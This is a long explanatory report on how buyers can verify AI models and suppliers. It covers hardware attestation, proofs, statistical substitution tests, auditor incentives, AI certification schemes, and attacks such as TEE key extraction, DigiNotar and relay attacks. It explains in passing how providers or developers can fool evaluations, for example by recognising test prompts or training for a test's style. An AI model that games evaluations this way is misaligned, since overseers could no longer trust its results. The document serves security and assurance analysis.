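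Auditors can also tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Most of the text should then match, which leaves the provider little room to change the model unnoticed. *DiFR* also compresses the model's internal values into short fingerprints. According to MATS, a research training programme, these fingerprints needed only two output tokens to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. *TOPLOC* uses a similar fingerprint and reports no false alarms or missed changes in its tests, even across different types of GPU.

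All of these checks require the weights, the full prompt and often the seed. Song notes that customers of a closed model have none of these, so they would need an auditor whom the developer trusts with its secrets.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the work by checking only a small part of each calculation. The server commits to the value of every neuron in the network. The verifier picks a random output neuron, recalculates its value from the neurons that feed into it, then does the same for one of those neurons, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated neurons works badly because false values tend to show up only in the later layers, so checks in early layers usually pass. Following a path cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. But the security argument covers only a server that swaps in a substantially different model, and the checks reveal parts of the model.

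### Testing the answers alone

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a customer who can only send prompts and read replies. The provider advertises one model but may be running a smaller or compressed version, a fine-tuned copy or a different model. Since a model's replies vary, the customer has to compare many of them with what the advertised model would produce. A useful test must detect substitutions without flagging honest providers.

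*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a way to check whether relays, services that resell access to other companies' models, serve the models they advertise. An auditor collects replies from a source known to run the advertised model and turns them into a statistical fingerprint. The auditor then compares the relay's replies with that fingerprint and can estimate what share came from another model. The tests covered 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT.

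*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows how uncertain the verdict can be. With samples of 80 replies, its test flagged 78% of cases in which a different model had written every reply. It also flagged 8% of cases in which the provider had only slightly changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, and 61% of cases in which the provider had changed how much the model reasoned before answering.

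Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers substitute a cheaper model, and the test flags 78% of them and 8% of the rest. It would flag 39 cheats and 76 honest providers, so a flag should lead to more testing before any accusation. If a provider sends only a tenth of its requests to the cheaper model, the average difference shrinks tenfold, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many replies.

A provider who recognises the test prompts can also send them to the real model and send everyone else's prompts to a cheaper one. The test also needs a trustworthy source for comparison. A customer can check a reseller against the original developer, but has nothing to check the developer against if it secretly changes its own model.

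### Choosing a method

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What stays secret | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and the measured software | Weights and prompts, from the machine's operator | Usually 1–21% extra on a GPU | 229 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Weights, if the system hides them | About 41–93 times the original computation | 400.7 billion parameters |
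| Commit and re-run | The log and whoever repeats the work | Weights and data, from everyone except the re-runner | The sampled share of the work, plus storage | 7 billion parameters, for the path check by Anchuri and colleagues |
| Statistical test | The source used for comparison | Everything except the replies | The price of the test prompts | Commercial models of undisclosed size |

For everyday use, hardware attestation gives the most evidence for the money if the customer trusts the chip maker. A proof is worth paying for when the customer does not, or when the evidence has to convince people who will never get access to the weights. Re-running the computation suits a regulator that can demand access, and statistical tests suit customers whose providers refuse to cooperate.

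Like hardware attestation, the other three methods cannot make up for a bad test. A developer could prove that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, but if all the requests were crudely worded, the model might still answer a politely worded one. Revealing the questions late stops the developer from training on those exact questions, but not from training for a familiar style of test. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate does not guarantee a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use. Similarly, a proof of training can show that a developer used a particular dataset, but not that the data is free of errors or planted harmful examples. Finding those problems takes a person or organisation able to judge the test and the data.

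## How certifiers establish the facts, and who pays them

A signature cannot show that a statement is true, so someone has to check the statement first. Even if a sealed meter in a supplier's chimney signs every pollution reading, a dishonest manager could move its probe into a clean pipe. To rule this out, someone has to inspect the chimney. The inspector usually works for a certifier, which the inspected firm usually chooses and pays.

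### From standard to certificate

Suppose Firm X wants to show that it manages its AI agents responsibly. It applies for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, which fits into a longer sequence:

1. The standard sets the requirements, such as assessing the risks of each AI system. Firm X decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover.
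2. Auditors collect evidence. They first review the firm's documents and the design of its controls, then check whether the controls work in practice.
3. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit reads the auditors' findings and decides whether Firm X passes.
4. The certifier issues a certificate, which lasts three years.
5. Auditors return every year to check that Firm X still complies. If it doesn't, the certifier can withdraw the certificate.

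Most of the certificate's value depends on the second step, which is also where a certifier can save the most money. A written policy doesn't show whether the agents follow it. Records of what the agents bought are better evidence, but auditors rarely have time to read them all, and a sample is weak evidence if Firm X chooses it.

An accreditation body checks the certifier, and this chain of checks ends at a root of trust, as a certificate chain on the web does. The British standards organisation BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by three national bodies, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

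A firm can also assess itself instead of hiring a certifier, which costs less but makes exaggeration more likely. In 2021 the American defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points on a government cybersecurity scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant told the firm in 2022 that its real score was −142, and the firm took almost a year to correct the record. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the US Justice Department's claims over this and other security failings.

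### What a badge tells the buyer

Even an independent audit makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on who applies. Imagine 1,000 sound suppliers and 1,000 unsound ones, so that a buyer who chooses blindly has a 50% chance of finding a sound one. A certifier passes 90% of sound applicants and 30% of unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a supplier with the badge is sound:

P(sound | badge) = P(badge | sound) P(sound) / [P(badge | sound) P(sound) + P(badge | unsound) P(unsound)]

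With equal numbers of sound and unsound suppliers, this is simply the number of sound suppliers with the badge divided by the number of all suppliers with it. Suppose 200 of the sound suppliers apply:

| How often unsound suppliers apply | Applicants | Suppliers with the badge | Chance that one with the badge is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as sound ones | 200 sound, 200 unsound | 180 sound, 60 unsound | 75% |
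| Twice as often | 200 sound, 400 unsound | 180 sound, 120 unsound | 60% |
| Four times as often | 200 sound, 800 unsound | 180 sound, 240 unsound | 43% |

In the last row, a supplier with the badge is less likely to be sound than one chosen at random. The certifier is three times as likely to pass a sound applicant as an unsound one, so the badge stops helping buyers once unsound suppliers are three times as likely as sound ones to apply. Unsound suppliers may well be keener to apply, because a firm with something to hide may have no other way to look respectable, while an honest firm with a long record may not need a badge.

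A certifier's rejection rate is a poor guide to how reliable its badge is. The certifier in the table rejects 40% of applicants in the first row and 58% in the last, so it appears stricter as its badge becomes less reliable. To make the badge in the last row reliable, it would have to reject more of the unsound applicants. If it passed only 5% of them, 82% of the suppliers with the badge would be sound.

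### A seal that marked worse websites

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that websites with a genuine privacy seal from TRUSTe, an American company, were less trustworthy than those without one. TRUSTe sold the seals to websites, which displayed them to reassure visitors. Edelman judged the sites' behavior using ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. SiteAdvisor also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

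Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address. Giving an email address to maxmoolah.com, a site with the seal that promised free gifts, led to 485 messages a week.

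TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed, and that all the others had to make changes before they passed. This does not rebut Edelman's finding, because a certifier can reject many applicants and still certify a group that is worse than websites in general. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices and its rules did not limit junk mail or unwanted software, so a site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. The study therefore shows that the seal was a bad guide to what visitors cared about, which is a different failing from TRUSTe breaking its own rules.

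TRUSTe's monitoring was weak too, relying mainly on sites' own assessments and on complaints from users. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a member to change anything. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping the promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

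BBBOnLine, a rival seal, examined applicants more closely. SiteAdvisor rated only three of 287 BBBOnLine sites as untrustworthy, although the sample is too small to be sure that they were better than average. The checks produced a backlog, and the programme stopped taking new applicants after issuing only about 630 certificates. Its thoroughness did not make it popular with websites, which could get TRUSTe's seal more easily.

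### How the padlock lost its meaning

For years, banks and shops told customers to look for a padlock in the browser before entering a card number. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and that a certificate authority had issued the site a certificate. Certificates used to cost money, and some authorities checked a company's papers before issuing one. Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, issues them for free. Its software automatically checks only that the applicant controls the web address.

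Fraudsters control their own web addresses, so they qualify for certificates too. PhishLabs, a security company, found the padlock on 25% of phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) in the third quarter of 2017 and on 49% a year later. The certificates correctly showed who controlled each address, but they had become almost free for everyone, so having one no longer distinguished honest sites from fraudulent ones. Making certificates almost free was still worthwhile, because it made encryption normal across the web. Google found in 2021 that only 11% of people in a study understood precisely what the padlock meant, and in 2023 it replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral symbol.

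Extended Validation certificates were supposed to fill the gap by checking the company's legal identity, and browsers used to display the company's name beside the web address. In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a genuine certificate in that name. The well-known payments company of the same name is registered in Delaware, and some browsers would have displayed the two names identically. Registering the company cost Carroll $100, and the certificate cost $77.

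Most visitors did not look at the company's name. When Google's researchers hid it from some Chrome users, they found no sign that people behaved differently, and Chrome and Firefox removed it from the address bar in 2019. Certifiers still checked companies as thoroughly as before, but the check had little value to visitors who never read the result.

### Why an auditor might look away

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to pass it, even if the client never offers a bribe or asks for a pass. Suppose an auditor expects to earn £10,000 a year in profit from a firm for the next five years, and the firm will leave if it fails the audit. If the firm should fail, reporting the truth costs the auditor £50,000. Suppose also that only one false pass in fifty is discovered, and that the auditor then loses £1 million in damages and lost business. A false pass costs the auditor £20,000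 on average, so it makes more money by lying.

A client can also shop around for a lenient auditor. If nineteen auditors out of twenty are strict, a bad firm only has to find the twentieth, and an auditor known to be lenient will attract such firms. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two credit agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

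The prospect of a job can have the same effect as a fee. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who later moved to a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they left. But a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had tended to enforce the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. US law imposes a waiting period on the riskiest moves. An accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year.

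### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends measurements to the regulator. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

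The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the other half got a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

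Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. For particulates, a type of air pollution, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The new system made false passes 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from attracting more honest auditors.

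The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits might reduce pollution much less where nobody acts on the results.

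Since every plant in the new system got every part of the reform, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor, and re-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. A fee below the cost of the work would tempt auditors to invent the numbers. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers took their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gujarat introduced random assignment in 2015.

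### What the remedies cost

Random assignment removes the £50,000 loss because the client can no longer dismiss the auditor for an honest report. If re-checks expose one false pass in five instead of one in fifty, the auditor's average loss from a false pass rises from £20,000 to £200,000.

Both remedies have drawbacks. In Gujarat the flat fee was 88% higher than what plants had been paying, not counting the cost of the re-checks. Random assignment can give a firm an auditor who knows little about its industry, and it stops good auditors from winning clients by doing better work. Random assignment also requires someone with the power to impose it. A pollution regulator has that power, but in a voluntary scheme a firm that dislikes its auditor can move to a different scheme. A large buyer could get around this by choosing and paying the auditor itself, though its suppliers might then face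 a separate audit from every customer.

Re-checks also need something that a second inspector can measure. Pollution measured ten days later is a fair comparison, and so is an AI model's score on a repeated test if the developer has kept the same version. It is much harder to re-check whether managers really discussed security at a meeting last March.

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they are negligent. At the time, TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seal at all. But courts would have to decide what a careful certifier would have done. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against the certifier in 2017, but a French appeal court found in 2021 that it had been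 negligent. Certifiers who fear such claims will probably charge more and may write narrower certificates.

### Reports without real audits

SOC 2 is the report that American companies most often ask for before trusting a software supplier with their data. An independent accountant examines the supplier's security and gives an opinion on it, using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. Many suppliers use software to collect the evidence. Delve, a startup that investors valued at $300 million, sold such software, and in March 2026 it faced accusations that much of the evidence was fake.

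The accusers were anonymous former customers writing as DeepDelver. In *Delve*, they alleged that the company gave its customers evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent the reports to firms that signed them without real checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade news site, the group examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and called 493 of them nearly identical.

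Delve denies this. Infinity Compliance quotes it as saying that it has never signed an audit report and that independent auditors make the final decision. According to Inc., the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. That is a reasonable explanation for the wording, since auditors do reuse text, but it does not explain how a board meeting that never took place could appear in the evidence, if that allegation is true. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup investor Y Combinator has since dropped the company. Delve's customers may suffer more than Delve does. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on the reports.

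Digital signatures would not have prevented any of this, because a real accounting firm was willing to sign. They would have helped at CaaStle, an American clothing-rental company. The SEC, the US financial regulator, alleges that its chief executive showed investors a forged audit report. An investor eventually contacted the accounting firm named on it and learned that the firm had not audited CaaStle for years. If the firm had digitally signed its reports, the investor's software could have detected the forgery in a second.

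Accountants had been worried about SOC 2 for other reasons. The Journal of Accountancy reported warnings that promises of "fast and easy" reports were threatening their credibility. The AICPA has since given guidance on SOC 2 risks to the peer reviewers who re-check accounting firms' work. It has also proposed new criteria for the reports and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Better criteria will help honest auditors, but an auditor who never looks at the evidence can still ignore them.

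### Certificates for AI in late 2026

Buyers of AI systems now meet several kinds of certificate, and they cover different things:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certifier that the client chooses and pays | Accreditation bodies |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | The scheme's owner runs the tests, and an auditor that the client chooses reviews the other evidence | The scheme's owner |
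| EU AI Act, internal control | A high-risk AI system | The system's provider | Public authorities, after the system is on sale |
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | A high-risk AI system | An approved body that the provider chooses and pays | National authorities |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the most independent structure of the voluntary schemes, but it certifies how a firm manages AI rather than the AI systems themselves. Firm X could keep excellent records of its risks, pass the audit and still run a purchasing agent that any clever supplier can trick.

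Under AIUC-1, certifiers examine the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched the standard in 2025 with more than 50 requirements on matters such as data leaks and unauthorised actions. A certificate lasts a year. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that holds one, it stays valid only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months. Such frequent testing has an advantage over a yearly visit because a developer can change the model behind an agent at any time.

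Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC wrote the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps clients find and fix gaps before the audit. The client decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit, so a company could have a simple, well-behaved agent certified and let customers assume that the certificate covers its others.

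AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money when a certified agent causes harm. This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid the claims itself, and more reliable than hoping that a court will find a careless certifier liable. But Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk. Part of that commission is conditional, and conditional commissions usually shrink when claims are high. AIUC therefore probably loses something when it certifies a bad agent, though less than an insurer would, and it has to weigh that loss against the business it gains from each new certificate.

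The scheme is growing quickly. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained certification for an agent that interviews its staff to record what they know. One of its executives told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigour but did not remove the risks. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor, joining firms such as Schellman and BSI. More auditors should lower prices and shorten waits, but they also give clients more chances to find a lenient one. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA is developing its own certification for AI systems with AIUC. It is still a pilot, and according to the Journal of Accountancy, the full launch is expected in early 2027.

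The European Union's AI Act requires a compliance assessment before a high-risk system is sold. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards. Both routes lead to the same CE mark, but an outside body's identification number follows the mark if that body did the assessment. A buyer who does not know this could easily mistake a self-assessment for an independent audit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

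*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes that national authorities, such as government AI safety institutes, accredit the outside evaluators of general-purpose models. This would separate approving evaluators from selling certificates. It would not change who pays the evaluators, so a regulator would still need to assign them or re-check their work.

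Buyers could also test these certificates as Edelman tested web seals, by comparing how often certified and uncertified agents cause harm. Insurers that cover both kinds of agent are well placed to do this because they see the claims.

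## Forged, stolen and rented credentials

A corrupt certifier signs a false statement with its own key. Outsiders can also get false claims past a correct check, without the certifier's help, in at least five ways:

| How the false claim passes | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a chip's signing key | WireTap and TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access to one suitable server, which the attacker may own |
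| Breaking into an issuer | DigiNotar, 2011 | A way into the issuer's network |
| Making a genuine device sign something false | Nikon's camera certificates, 2025 | One ordinary camera |
| Relaying a genuine attestation | CVE-2026-33697, 2026 | A temporary key from the genuine server |
| Using someone else's credential | North Korean workers in American jobs, 2020–2023 | A stolen or rented identity |

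### Chip keys for under $1,000

Every hardware attestation depends on a key that should never leave the chip maker's protected hardware and software. In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extract such keys from Intel servers. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, to record the encrypted data passing through. The same data at the same memory address always looks the same when encrypted, so patterns in the recording can reveal a secret. The attacker must also control the operating system, as the server's owner already does.

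WireTap works on an older generation of memory and TEE.fail on the current one. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

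An attacker with an extracted key can sign a report about any program on any computer. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust.

The attack also affected NVIDIA's scheme, because NVIDIA did not tie a GPU's attestation to a particular virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. A customer could believe that a protected GPU was handling their chats with a language model when the machine's operator could read everything. On AMD's newest chips, the researchers extracted keys belonging to a program inside the TEE.

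Researchers tested the attacks on copies of real systems. One target was Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of about $57 million, which gives every participating machine the same master key. Compromising one machine was therefore enough to expose all the network's confidential transactions.

The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it does not promise its TEEs will resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that, for the same reason, it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin, for *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), that physical controls reduce the risk. But Goodin also found that NVIDIA had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen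 other organisations had made similarly misleading claims.

No fix is close. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how its current chips encrypt memory. Its early TEEs for personal computers used stronger encryption, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory, and servers may need a terabyte. Sakurai concluded in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

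AMD's older EPYC Milan processors have a worse problem. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the chips' root secret using software alone. An attacker with this secret can sign as if the chip had the latest firmware, even though AMD's use of version numbers is meant to prevent this. The attack requires control of the server and its firmware, which a dishonest cloud operator has.

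AMD replied that it did not need to act because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed, but disclosure does not protect customers from forged reports. The flawed start-up code is permanently built into the chip, so a cautious verifier should probably reject this generation of chips.

### Breaking into an issuer

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google's websites, to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, and could have read the users' email. The cost of the break-in to the intruder is unknown.

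DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it publicly. It revoked the false certificates it could find and missed the one for Google. In late August a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate.

Because DigiNotar could not say exactly which certificates the intruder had signed, browser makers rejected all its certificates, including the genuine ones. Dutch government websites depended on them, and Microsoft delayed the update that blocked them by a week in the Netherlands at the government's request. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

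### Real signatures on misleading evidence

In August 2025 Nikon enabled its Z6III camera to sign photographs under C2PA, a standard for recording where an image came from. Within weeks a photographer used one of the camera's ordinary features to make it sign a picture it had not taken. This required a camera that cost about $2,500 but no stolen key. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate issued through it, including those of honest photographers.

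In a relay attack, the attacker misuses a genuine attestation. Suppose Firm X's agent wants to send confidential data to a server running an approved program. An attacker accepts the connection, shows the agent the real server's attestation and passes messages between the two. The agent gets correct answers and doesn't detect the attacker, who reads the data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

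Many systems try to prevent relays by including the connection's temporary key in the attestation. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes how this can fail in Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on confidential data. The platform's attestation covers the temporary key but not the connection itself, so an attacker who extracts the key can reuse the attestation on another connection. The attacker could get the key through physical access or through software that infers secrets from the chip's behaviour. There was no patch when NIST published the entry in March 2026.

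*TLS and TEEs*, a post about Cocos AI's design, reports that the researchers who found the flaw also listed Meta's Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features, as vulnerable. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail*, says that three draft internet standards share the weakness and that five more catalogue entries are coming.

Sardar, one of the discoverers, also points out that the flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while TEE.fail has none. This is a poor comparison, because TEE.fail has no catalogue entry, and the chip makers exclude physical attacks from their promises however much damage those attacks do. The relay also works only after an attacker has extracted a key, and TEE.fail makes this easier.

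### What each forgery costs

Each dishonest supplier that fakes a costly signal has to pay for its own fake, so if each fake costs c, n fakes cost nc. Breaking a signing key costs F once, after which signing is almost free, so n forgeries cost about F/n each. If F is $1,000, a single forgery costs $1,000, but 10,000 forgeries cost 10 cents each. Even if the server and the attacker's time raised the total to $20,000, 10,000 forgeries would cost only $2 each.

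A cheap credential deters cheats only if f + pL > V, where f is the cost of one forgery, p the chance of getting caught, L the penalty and V the value of being believed. A forger who has a signing key can bring f close to zero, which leaves only the expected penalty pL as a deterrent. An anonymous forger in another country may never face a penalty, so verifiers also have to limit how often a forger can use the key.

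Suppose they catch each forgery with probability q and revoke the key the first time they catch one. The forger then makes 1/q forgeries on average. If each is worth V, including the last, the forger earns V/q and loses money overall if V/q < F. With F = $1,000 and V = $20:

| Chance of catching each forgery | Average number before revocation | Cost of each | Forger's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
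| 10% | 10 | $100 | −$800 |
| 2% | 50 | $20 | $0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1 | $19,000 |

Even fairly weak checks can make small frauds unprofitable, because catching one forgery stops all the others that use the same key, whereas catching one person with a fake diploma does nothing to stop other fake diplomas.

But the calculation assumes that the forgeries happen one at a time and revocation is immediate. A program could send all 10,000 forgeries in a few minutes, long before anyone updated a revocation list. Verifiers can reduce the damage by limiting how many transactions they accept under one key each day. The forger can also reuse the equipment, so breaking a second key may cost little more than the price of another server.

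### Borrowed and rented keys

A holder's signature on a verifier's nonce shows that someone used the right private key, but not who used it or on whose behalf. The owner may have lost the key to a thief, given a friend a copy, or agreed to sign whatever a paying customer sends. In the last case, the key never leaves the owner's phone, and the signature is identical to one the owner makes for their own purposes.

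Employers have already faced the same problem with ordinary identity documents. Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, helped North Korean IT workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at 309 American companies. The companies sent work laptops to Chapman's home, and the workers controlled the laptops from abroad so that they themselves appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

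Renting is especially damaging to personhood credentials, which are meant to show that the holder is a real person without revealing who. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposed that an issuer give each person at most one, so that a website could limit everyone to one account. But someone who rents credentials from 10,000 people can open 10,000 accounts.

People have already sold credentials on a small scale. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises and gives each person one digital ID. In 2023 news sites reported that traders in China were selling these IDs for $30 or less. At $30 each, 10,000 fake people would cost $300,000, compared with $1,000 for someone who had broken a suitable signing key. The cost of renting rises with every fake, much like the cost of a costly signal, while the cost of forging does not. A personhood credential can therefore stop someone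 from buying fake reviews worth $5 each, even if it cannot stop them from collecting $100 sign-up bonuses.

A customer can also use the same rented credential on many websites. A separate pseudonym for each site stops the customer from opening two accounts on one site, but not from opening one account on each of a thousand sites. The separate pseudonyms also make it harder for the sites to notice that these accounts all use the same credential.

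One way to raise the price of renting a credential is to make lending it riskier for the owner. In 2001 the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya described credentials that people can share only by sharing everything else tied to the same secret, which might include access to a bank account. This discourages people from handing over a key, but an owner who keeps the key and signs at the renter's request risks much less. People who badly need $30 may accept the risk anyway.

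Another approach keeps the key in a phone's security chip, so that the owner cannot copy it. A renter then needs the phone or the owner's cooperation, though Chapman's laptops show that remote control can get around this. Requiring such a phone also shuts out people who don't have one, and anyone who loses theirs has to prove their identity again.

Requiring a fingerprint or face scan for each signature gives better evidence that the owner is present. If a website requires a scan every hour, the owner cannot easily rent out the credential while asleep. But a renter can still pay the owner to do the scans, and honest users have to do the extra scans too. Some people's fingerprints are hard to read, and nobody can replace a fingerprint after a thief copies it.

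Preventing people from enrolling twice is harder than recognising a phone's owner, because the issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. If the scanner wrongly matches one pair of people in a million and 10 million people have enrolled, each new applicant will match ten strangers on average, so the issuer would turn away almost every honest applicant. The issuer therefore needs a much more accurate measurement, which is one reason World scans irises. The issuer also has to keep some form of that data to compare with later applicants.

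### Catching forgeries sooner

The DigiNotar attack led Google engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. Chrome now rejects a publicly issued certificate unless it comes with signed promises from several log operators to record it. An intruder at a certificate authority can still issue a false certificate for a bank, but the bank can find it in the logs and have it revoked.

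A log of this kind hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash, which other people have already saved. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs only about 30 hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves roughly one. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so observers also need to compare the final hashes they receive.

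In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. But logs help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address used by Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs such logs itself, did not notice them until September 2025.

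Logging also has to be compulsory, because if a forger shows a false chip attestation to a single customer who does not check a log, no one else will have a record of it to find.

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when nobody notices a theft. Until March 2026, a web certificate could last 398 days. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 47 in March 2029. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for half the certificate's lifetime on average, so cutting the limit from 398 days to 47 reduces that time from 199 days to about 24. Shorter lifetimes don't help against an intruder who controls the issuer and can sign new certificates. Similarly, replacing a chip's signing key doesn't help if the attacker has the root secret behind it, as Shen and Qin did.

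### Making the first forgery harder

Requiring matching attestations from several makers' chips makes a result harder to forge but a secret easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three makers' chips. The chance of forging the result falls from 10% to 0.1%, because the attacker must break all three, while the chance of stealing a secret that all three machines hold rises from 10% to 27%, because breaking any one is enough. The arrangement therefore suits a public calculation better than one involving private data. In practice the chances are not independent, since the same $1,000 of equipment worked against both Intel and AMD.

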